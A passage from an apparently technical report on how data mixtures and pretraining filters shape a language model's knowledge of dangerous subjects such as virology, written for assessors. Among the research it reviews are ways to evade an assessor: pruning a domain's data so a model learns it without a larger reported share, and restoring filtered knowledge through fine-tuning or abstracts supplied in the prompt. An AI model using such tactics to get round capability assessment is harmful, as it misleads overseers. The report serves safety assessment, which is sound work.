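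They are better known for larger gains from code, of 8.2 percent in reasoning and 4.2 percent in world knowledge. Those gains came from a different recipe, which trained a model first on equal parts code and text and then mainly on text. The order of the data made a large difference. One model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90 percent text, so its data was 55 percent code overall. Another trained on 400 billion tokens with 50 percent code throughout. Despite the similar overall shares, the model that finished on text scored 17 percent higher on world knowledge, and the other scored 55 percent higher on programming.

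The kind of code also mattered. When the team replaced a tenth of a training set made up entirely of code from the web with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified, programming scores rose by 45 percent and reasoning scores by 9 percent. Both mixtures were 100 percent code, so a regression on the share of code would have predicted no change. An assessor who knows only that a developer kept biology at 3 percent of the training data could miss a similar improvement in the quality of the biology data.

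### Converting loss into accuracy

The other route to a score goes through the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a model's task loss from its size and number of training tokens, using the standard scaling law. Task loss is the loss on the correct answers to a test's questions, which they measure in bits per byte. They then convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

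$$\text{score} = c + \frac{100 - c}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here c is the score from guessing, L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and 100 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that c is 25, and take k = 10 and L₀ = 1.0:

| Task loss | Score | Gain from the last 0.2 fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 26.3% | – |
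| 1.2 | 33.9% | 7.6 points |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 28.6 points |
| 0.8 | 91.1% | 28.6 points |
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 7.6 points |

A fall in loss from 1.6 to 1.4 would have added only about 1 point to the score. A small proxy model in that range would seem to gain almost nothing from better data, while an equal fall in loss could greatly raise the score of a larger model near the middle of the curve.

The curve also means that an error shared by both models no longer cancels, as it did when the assessor compared losses. Suppose a change in data lowers the true task loss from 1.4 to 1.3, which raises the score in this example by 2.2 points. If the assessor predicts both losses 0.2 too low, they will forecast a drop from 1.2 to 1.1 and a gain of 11.2 points. The predicted difference in loss is correct, but the predicted gain in score is about five times the true gain.

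The curve relating task loss to benchmark score is steeper for some tests than for others. On the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a fall of 0.05 in task loss raises the score by at most about 4.5 points on MMLU and about 11.5 on HellaSwag. An assessor therefore needs a separate curve for each test, fitted to models that score clearly above chance.

Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which task loss doesn't measure. A common way to score a multiple-choice question is to calculate the loss on each option and count the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Training on more biology text might raise the probability of both the right answer to a question about viruses and a plausible wrong one, and the task loss would then fall without any gain in accuracy.

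Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that includes the wrong answers. It tracked accuracy more closely overall, but a small error in predicting it leads to a large error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy rises from chance to 83 percent as the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.65. For a model with 7 billion parameters, using this measure instead of task loss raised the error in the MMLU forecast from 0.6 to 9.0 points.

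### Equal general loss and unequal task loss

Many researchers use the loss on general text in place of task loss, because it is easy to measure and a single forecast can then serve for every test. This works only if models with the same general loss also do equally well on the task. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when that holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related one loss to another with a shifted power law:

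$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{general}} - E_{\text{general}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two E terms are the irreducible losses for models trained on a given dataset, and K and κ are fitted constants. Training a model for longer or making it larger moves it along this curve. The team changed one part of the training set-up at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

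Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read or the optimizer settings had almost no effect, and changing the tokenizer usually had little. Replacing Llama, a transformer like most language models, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, barely shifted the curve.

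The table compares three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different collection. FineWeb-Edu is the filtered educational web text described earlier, and this version of the Pile excludes the copyrighted parts. General loss is the average loss on held-out text from five collections, and the last three columns give task losses.

| Training data | General loss | Average of five tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
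|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models have the same general loss, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest general loss but does worse on the tests than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. By contrast, a Mamba model trained on C4 has an average task loss of 4.75, almost the same as that of the Llama model trained on C4.

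The data do shift the curve, but the averages in the table exaggerate how far. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between the first two models. On the other four tests, the average gap is only 0.16, and the C4 model does slightly better on two of them. The MMLU figures are also unstable. A FineWeb-Edu model with 365 million parameters had a loss of 3.52 on MMLU, against 2.24 for the one with 417 million, but the two differed by no more than 0.13 on any other test. The larger model's lower loss on MMLU may have more to do with learning the format of the questions than with knowing the answers.

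For an assessor, this means a curve fitted to models trained on the developer's old mixture may be wrong for the new one. Adding biology might lower the loss on virology questions without changing the general loss. Measuring the task loss directly avoids this problem, and it is useful even for weak models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the power law also fitted the ARC-Challenge loss of Mamba models whose accuracy never rose above chance. However, they compared whole datasets and offer no formula for how far the curve moves when one domain's share of the data goes from 3 to 6 percent.

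### How often scores follow a regular trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores on most tests don't follow a clean S-curve as loss falls, which makes them hard to forecast. They re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tests. On 18 of these, or 39 percent, the score improved in a straight line after a simple transformation of the general loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

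The choice of text for measuring general loss could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the team measured general loss on C4 text. When the team measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve faster. RedPajama contains far more code than C4, so its models have a lower loss on code at the same level of reading skill. They therefore seem to read worse than C4 models with the same loss on code.

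Bhagia and colleagues seem to contradict this pessimism. They trained 16 small "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and one with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The ladder took about 1 percent of the compute of the two targets. Errors are in percentage points:

| Test | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
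|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQA | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The same ladder predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on three of the tests to within 3 points. That model took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in Shukor and colleagues' forecasts.

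The two papers' results are closer than their headline claims. The ladder's forecasts were within about 2 points on four of the eight tests, and that success rate of half is close to the other paper's 39 percent. The ladder's two worst forecasts were on school science tests. Both were too low, by 8 to 11 points, which is the more dangerous direction for an assessor. Yet Magnusson and colleagues had ranked datasets well on this subject using small models, so ranking two datasets on a test can be easy even when forecasting the score is hard.

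### What makes a test predictable

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Bhagia and colleagues used only well-known multiple-choice tests and excluded two, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisy. Lourie and colleagues kept every test in the earlier study, including unusual tasks on which small models may show no ability.

They also used different standards. Lourie and colleagues count a flat stretch followed by a jump as irregular because a straight line can't describe it. An S-curve can describe it if some of the small models are already past the flat part. If all of them still score at chance, their scores give no information about where the rise begins.

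The experimental set-up can determine which of these patterns appears. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on the same ten tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one team's results and followed a clean trend in the other's. One difference was that the first team offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, one team's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend, but a trend emerged in the other team's wider range.

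The format of the questions has an even larger effect. The ladder forecasts are for a format that scores each option separately and takes the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model reads all the options and must produce the letter of the right one. Small models can't do this, regardless of what they know. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores in this format stayed at chance until around step 70,000 of 928,000, rose sharply on every test at once, and then improved slowly. This suggests that the model had learned to answer with letters, since it is unlikely to have learned science and everyday reasoning at the same moment.

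Bhagia and colleagues could still forecast MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only with checkpoints from the large models themselves, taken from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter model's. An assessor who wants to forecast scores on a virology test with lettered answers would need access to similar checkpoints, or would have to rescore the test by loss.

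Some of the error is noise. On a test of 500 questions, a true accuracy of 50 percent comes with a standard error of 2.2 points from chance, compared with 0.4 on a test as large as MMLU. Specialised tests of dangerous knowledge tend to be small, because experts must write them. An assessor can estimate another kind of noise in advance by measuring how much the loss on a test fluctuates across a small model's last checkpoints. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting the 7-billion-parameter model's loss into accuracy.

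A more recent paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), still describes the record of forecasting test scores as mixed. It notes that carefully chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. It also gives the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" to the finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data are the same.

That condition fails in the case that interests the assessor. Bhagia and colleagues trained their ladder and their targets on a single mixture, and they forecast the large models' performance before annealing, which changes the mixture. A developer could train one ladder on the old mixture and another on the new one, measure both on the same virology questions, and compare the two forecasts. For a model like the 13-billion-parameter target, the two ladders together would take less than 3 percent of the compute of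 the full run. But because Bhagia and colleagues used only one mixture, their results don't establish whether the difference between two such forecasts would match the difference between two large models.

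## Knowledge that appears only above a threshold proportion

In every formula described so far, a small change in a domain's share changes the loss by a small amount. Xinran Gu and colleagues (not the Gu and colleagues who measured the critical mixture ratio) found an exception in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They trained models on web text mixed with a smaller share of text containing facts found nowhere else. The models learned almost none of these facts when the share was below a threshold, and most of them when it was slightly above.

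### Invented biographies in web text

The biographies described invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer were chosen at random, so a model could only know them by memorising them. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. To test recall, the team gave the model the start of a sentence about a person and counted the completion as correct only if it gave exactly the right fact. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu.

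The first experiment varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. At each of four biography shares between 10 and 40 percent of the training data, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, and recall rose quickly to more than 60 percent once the model passed a critical size. The critical size was smaller when the share of biographies was larger.

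The second experiment fixed the model size and varied the share:

| Parameters | Biographies | Shares with almost no recall | Recall at higher shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Improves steadily above 30% |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | About 80% at a share of 40% |

Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold.

A low share means fewer repetitions of each biography, so Xinran Gu and colleagues tested whether the models just needed more training. They trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens with a 20 percent share, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and recall was still close to zero. At higher shares the model did eventually learn, but as the share fell towards the threshold, the training needed to reach 40 percent recall grew at least exponentially with 1 divided by the share. An assessor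 therefore can't convert a change in share into an equivalent amount of extra training here, even though *BiMix*'s law would allow it.

### Competition for limited capacity

Xinran Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to a model's limited capacity to store information. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measured this capacity in very small models that memorised facts, and found about 2 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, even when the training sequences are random. A model with 70 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 140 million bits, and any capacity it uses for biographies is unavailable for web text.

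Suppose a model has a capacity of M bits and uses x of them for biographies. A simplified version of the argument writes its total training loss as

$$L(x) = r\,(L_0 - bx) + (1-r)\left(E + \frac{A}{(M-x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here r is the share of biographies, L₀ is the loss on them when the model has stored none, and b is how much each stored bit reduces that loss. The second bracket is the loss on web text, which falls as a power law in the capacity left for it. E, A and α are constants.

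The two kinds of text give different returns on capacity. Each bit spent on biographies is worth the same as the last until the model has stored them all, because the facts are independent and equally common. On web text the returns diminish, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. Storing the first fact is worthwhile only if the weighted gain on biographies exceeds the weighted loss on web text:

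$$r\,b > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If this condition fails, storing any facts would raise the total loss, so the best model of that size stores none. Longer training doesn't help, because the condition doesn't depend on training length. If the condition holds, the model moves capacity from web text to biographies until the returns are equal or it has stored every fact.

How sharp the rise is depends on how much of the capacity the facts would fill. Take α = 0.3, a threshold of 10 percent and facts that would fill a fifth of the model's capacity. If one ignores the slight fall in the share of web text, the formula gives these results:

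| Share of biographies | Facts stored |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 11% | 35% |
| 12% | 65% |
| 13% | 91% |
| 13.4% or more | All |

If the facts filled only a twentieth of the capacity, the model would store all of them by a share of 10.7 percent.

Xinran Gu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it describes the best possible model of a given capacity, which real training may not find. There is indirect evidence that real models do reallocate capacity as they grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* trained small, medium and large models on one fixed mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one reduced the training loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium for mathematics, and 4.3 times as much for knowledge. These ratios should have been similar if every model had divided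 its capacity in the same proportions and both losses responded to capacity at similar rates. The difference could therefore come from reallocation or from different rates of response.

### How the threshold falls with model size

Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the threshold share r*:

$$\frac{r^{*}}{1-r^{*}} = \frac{\alpha A}{b}\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

For small shares, the left side is nearly r*. Since M is proportional to the number of parameters, the threshold scales as model size to the power −(α + 1). If the exponent is −1.3, a model ten times larger has a threshold about 20 times lower, because 10^1.3 is about 20.

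The team estimated α for FineWeb-Edu at 0.283, which predicts that the threshold frequency scales with model size to the power −1.283. To measure this exponent directly, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and found the frequency below which models of each size failed to recall the facts. The measured exponent was −1.152. At that value, a model ten times larger would have a threshold about 14 times lower, rather than the predicted 19. For a model a thousand times larger, the threshold would be about 2,900 times lower, rather than 7,100, so extrapolating from a small proxy to a frontier model would give only a rough estimate.

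The quantization model, an earlier theory of scaling laws that *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* extends to mixtures, gives the same relation. It assumes that knowledge consists of separate units, that the frequency of the kth most common unit is proportional to k^(−a), and that a model with capacity for N units learns the N most common. The rarest unit it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−a), and the model's loss falls as N^(−(a−1)). A loss exponent of 0.283 therefore means that a is 1.283, which gives a threshold exponent of −1.283 here too.

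In both versions, the threshold applies to how often each fact appears. If the same share of training text covers four times as many people, each biography appears a quarter as often and the return b falls to a quarter, so the threshold share rises about fourfold. This helps explain why the 410-million-parameter model didn't need a smaller share than the 70-million-parameter one. But the formula still predicts a threshold for the larger model that is less than half that of the smaller one. The larger model had seen each biography fewer times, so it may have been further from the best model for its size.

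### Forecasts from the wrong side of the threshold

If the threshold were 10 percent, as in the invented example, a developer who trained models with shares of 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent would see no gain in recall. The loss on biographies might still fall as the models learned the sentence patterns and the names of common cities, and Ye and colleagues' exponential law could fit that fall closely. But the developer could not tell from any measurement below the threshold what would happen above it.

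The law is just as likely to fail when it is used to predict the effect of lowering the share. Above 13.4 percent the model knows every fact, so a developer with measurements at 15, 20 and 30 percent would also see little change. A law fitted to those measurements would predict that the model loses hardly any knowledge if the share is cut to 5 percent, although it would then learn none of the facts. An assessor could wrongly conclude from this that the share of a dangerous subject doesn't matter.

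The same thing happens when small models stand in for large ones. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent at 100 million parameters and the exponent is −1.3:

| Parameters | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.025% |
| 100 billion | 0.0013% |

If a developer raises the share from 3 to 6 percent, proxies with 100 million parameters learn none of the facts at either share, while a model with 1 billion learns them at both. In this idealised example, the change makes a large difference only to models with between about 150 and 250 million parameters. A frontier model could therefore learn the facts even at 3 percent, and no comparison of small proxies would show this.

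The ranking of mixtures can also reverse as model size increases. A small model below its threshold gains little from biographies, which take the place of web text, so its best mixture contains few or none. A larger model might do better with many. Shukor and colleagues' additive law can't represent this reversal, and their joint law allows only a smooth change with size. The formula in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* starts from the same idea of competition for capacity but is also smooth. Its derivation assumes that the loss on each data component falls as a power law in the capacity used for it, and that the components' weights vary only slightly between mixtures. Neither assumption fits a set of isolated facts near its threshold.

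Small proxies can still choose good mixtures in practice. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to find a mid-training mixture that beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model. But doubling the model's size lowers the threshold only about 2.5 times, so few facts would lie between the two thresholds. *Olmix* found close agreement between small proxies and 1-billion-parameter models, but this could hide a reversal that affects only a small specialised domain. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small proxies tend to become inaccurate on harder subjects such as mathematics and code, and attributes this to too little training, so limited capacity is not the only cause of misleading proxies.

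### Two ways to get a model past the threshold

Xinran Gu and colleagues tried two remedies that make facts appear more often without giving the domain a larger share of the mixture. The first is to discard part of the dataset at random. If a developer keeps a quarter of the biographies at the same overall share, each appears four times as often. A model that was below the threshold for the whole set may then learn most of the remaining quarter, and so learn more facts in total. The second is to rewrite the facts in a compact form, such as a name followed by a short list of attributes, and add these versions to the mixture, so that the same number of tokens repeats each fact more often.

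Both remedies increased recall on the invented biographies and on a collection about real people. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also describes separate work in which pruning the training data helped models use their limited capacity to memorise.

A developer could use either method on a specialised subject and report the same mixture as before. Deleting half of a biology collection could allow a small model to learn the rest, even though it might look like a precaution. This is another reason for an assessor to ask how many distinct documents a domain contains, as well as its share of the mixture.

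### Real subjects contain common and rare facts

The biographies all appeared equally often, which makes a single jump more likely. In a real subject, some facts appear in every textbook and others in only one paper. Xinran Gu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply directly to such uneven data.

Suppose that the kth most common fact in virology has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and that a model learns the 20,000 most common facts when virology makes up 3 percent of its training data. Doubling that share doubles the frequency of every fact, so the 40,000th fact becomes as common as the 20,000th was. If the model has spare capacity, it now learns about 40,000 facts. If frequencies fall more steeply, in proportion to k^(−1.5), it learns about 32,000. Each fact has its own threshold, but the total number learned rises gradually because different facts cross their thresholds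 at different proportions.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* derives its smooth curves in this way. Within each domain, skill frequencies follow a power law, so changing the mixture changes how far down the domain's list of skills the model learns. The theory assumes that rare skills are specific to one domain, but in a simulation its predictions stayed accurate even when domains shared up to 40 percent of their rare skills. If frequencies follow a power law over a wide enough range, a smooth mixing law can therefore accurately predict the average loss on virology without predicting whether the model learns any particular fact.

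Some specialised collections are more like the biographies because they contain many facts that appear with nearly equal frequency. Examples include a database with one entry for each chemical compound and a set of protocols that each appear once. A developer who gives such a collection a larger share of the pretraining data could push most of its facts across the threshold together.

Tests on real facts also show that frequency matters, though they don't show a single jump for a whole subject. Xinran Gu and colleagues tested released models on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities. They used each entity's popularity as a rough measure of how often it appears in training text. The popularity an entity needed for models to answer reliably about it fell approximately as a power of model size. This fits the theory, but popularity also affects how many different ways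 a fact appears in text, and the models differed in more than size.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers further trained finished models on documents about real entities. The models learned little or nothing about rare entities, some of which no model learned at all. They learned about common entities but then partly forgot them. When the researchers extended the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 100 passes, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. An assessor who watched only the loss would have missed this collapse, because the model's perplexity on the text kept falling until it levelled off. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the limit on what the models could learn may be tighter than in pretraining.

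### Thresholds for skills

A skill makes better use of a model's capacity than an isolated fact. Storing one person's birth city helps only when that person comes up, but a rule for calculating a slope helps with every pair of points. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) makes the related point that if one stored fact answers ten questions through known rules, the model needs only a tenth as many independent facts to answer them all. Such knowledge should therefore be worth storing even when it makes up a smaller share of the training data, although the model's capacity is still limited.

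The change at the threshold can still be abrupt. Xinran Gu and colleagues also found phase transitions when they mixed web text with exercises in two simple skills, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest number in a list. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identified three phases during training as models learned to compare two entities, and showed in controlled experiments that the composition of the data determines which phases occur and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text.

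Model size doesn't always determine when such a change occurs. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses the token that followed it to predict the next one. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that when these heads emerge in training doesn't depend on model size. A small proxy model may therefore be more useful for predicting a general mechanism like this than for predicting knowledge of rare facts.

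Finding the fault in a failed virology experiment probably requires both skills and many facts. Performance on such a task may not improve gradually, even if the model's factual knowledge does. If the task requires ten independent facts and the model has learned 80 percent of the relevant ones, it will have all ten only 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it will have all ten 60 percent of the time. An assessor could therefore see a sharp rise on the complete task after a modest change in the data, so it would help to test the facts individually too.

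## Removing a dangerous subject from the training data

A developer who wants a model to know little about a dangerous subject can filter that subject out of the pretraining text. This reduces the subject's share of the data mixture towards zero, and other text takes its place. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge before training an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Experiments with such filters are the most direct public evidence on how training data affect a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

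A filter misses some of the subject and removes some harmless text. If the subject starts with a share h, and the filter removes a fraction ρ of it and a fraction f of everything else, the remaining share is

$$h' = \frac{h(1-\rho)}{h(1-\rho) + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a dangerous subject makes up 1 percent of the training text (h), and a filter removes 98 percent of that subject's text (ρ) and 8 percent of all other text (f). The subject's share falls to 0.022 percent of the remaining text. The filter removes 8.9 percent of all text, and almost nine-tenths of what it removes is harmless. Much of this harmless text probably comes from related subjects, which a filter easily confuses with the target, so their shares fall too.

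### Deep Ignorance: filtering biology for a 6.9B model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific text and instructions. The researchers measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions about subjects close to biological weapons.

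The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on these subjects. The strict version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in the late phase. The two-stage version passes flagged documents to a small classifier and discards only those the classifier rates as relevant, which removed 5.0 percent of the documents in the late phase. Using both stages throughout took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The filtered models went through their remaining data slightly more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

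A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a cloze format, which scores each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. Random guessing scores about 25 percent in both formats.

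| Filter, main phase | Filter, late phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

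All four filters lowered the biology scores and left the general average about the same. The differences between the filters are mostly within the noise, because a score of 35 percent on 868 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. The two formats give different estimates of how much knowledge remains. The filtered models kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on multiple choice, but almost none in the cloze format. The remaining multiple-choice lead may come from general biology or from shortcuts that the team did not remove.

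The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on papers about the filtered subjects for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

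Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did, because they could still read an abstract and use it even though they lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. An assessor who tests a filtered model without documents or web search could therefore underestimate what it can do with them.

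### A smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar test covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models, described only as medium-sized, on equal numbers of documents, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model scored 30.8 percent on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7 percent for the unfiltered one. They found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose.

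The headline figure for this result is a 33 percent reduction, which counts only the part of the score above the 25 percent expected from guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

The score fell by 2.9 percentage points, and each score has a stated margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be between about 22 and 44 percent. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 42 percent of the lead on multiple choice and all of it in the cloze format. The two experiments used different models and questions, and the Anthropic model had little knowledge to lose, so the comparison doesn't show which filter was better.

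Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents poorly predicts its effect on a model. Their most accurate classifier was a large language model given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the synthetic documents used to test the classifiers were too different from real training text.

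### Filtering single tokens

A subject rarely fills whole documents. A news story may contain two sentences about a disease, and a filter that works on documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filtering with filtering individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving the models' knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

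Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of documents. In the documents their document filter removed, only half of the tokens were medical. They tried two forms of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did at the same loss on medical text. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, they did slightly worse on biology and about as well on other subjects.

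### Expressing the effect as lost compute

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They take a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount. Here is an invented series of unfiltered models:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss on medical text |
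|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.60 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.85 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.54 |

If a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a loss of 3.20 on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10¹⁸, the slowdown is 100. This expresses the effect of a data change as a difference in training compute, much as a change in mixture can be converted into extra training length.

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on medical text than filtered ones as compute increased.

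A very large slowdown can correspond to a moderate difference in loss. If the unfiltered loss falls as a power of compute with exponent α, the slowdown is

$$S = \left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where both models used the same compute. In the invented series, α is about 0.05, so a slowdown of 30 means a loss 19 percent higher and a slowdown of 7,000 means a loss 56 percent higher. If α were 0.1, the same 56 percent gap would give a slowdown of only 84. The result therefore depends heavily on the slope of the unfiltered curve.

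The figure of 7,000 also seems to lie outside the range of the measurements. If the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, as in compute-optimal training, the largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered match with 7,000 times less compute would then have to be extrapolated from the curve below the smallest model. The figure for document filtering doesn't require this extrapolation.

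An assessor should also consider how capable the filtered model would still be on the removed subject. If a frontier model is trained with 10²⁵ operations and the slowdown is 30, its loss on that subject would match that of an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²³ operations, a little over half of Chinchilla's compute. A model trained with that much compute is still capable, although the slowdown would be larger than 30 if it kept growing with scale.

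### Related subjects fill part of the gap

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can learn about one domain from neighbouring ones. Protein language models predict hidden parts of protein sequences instead of words. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested how well they ranked the effects of mutations.

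Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered models' rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.196. The filtered models, which had trained on no viral proteins, still improved by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. So a larger model can improve in a domain absent from its data, although more slowly.

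The effect was also very uneven within the domain. Among the viral families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78 percent of the largest model's total increase in loss on viral proteins. The unfiltered models had done best on that family. The filter barely affected mutation prediction for two other families. An assessor who saw only the average would think that filtering had weakened the model across the whole domain.

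Text on a related subject can raise test scores even when its content is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues added synthetic documents with false claims about the filtered biology, hoping to make their models more resistant, but the documents often raised the biology scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If biology scores rise after a developer adds general biology text, the increase may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the vocabulary.

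### What the filter misses

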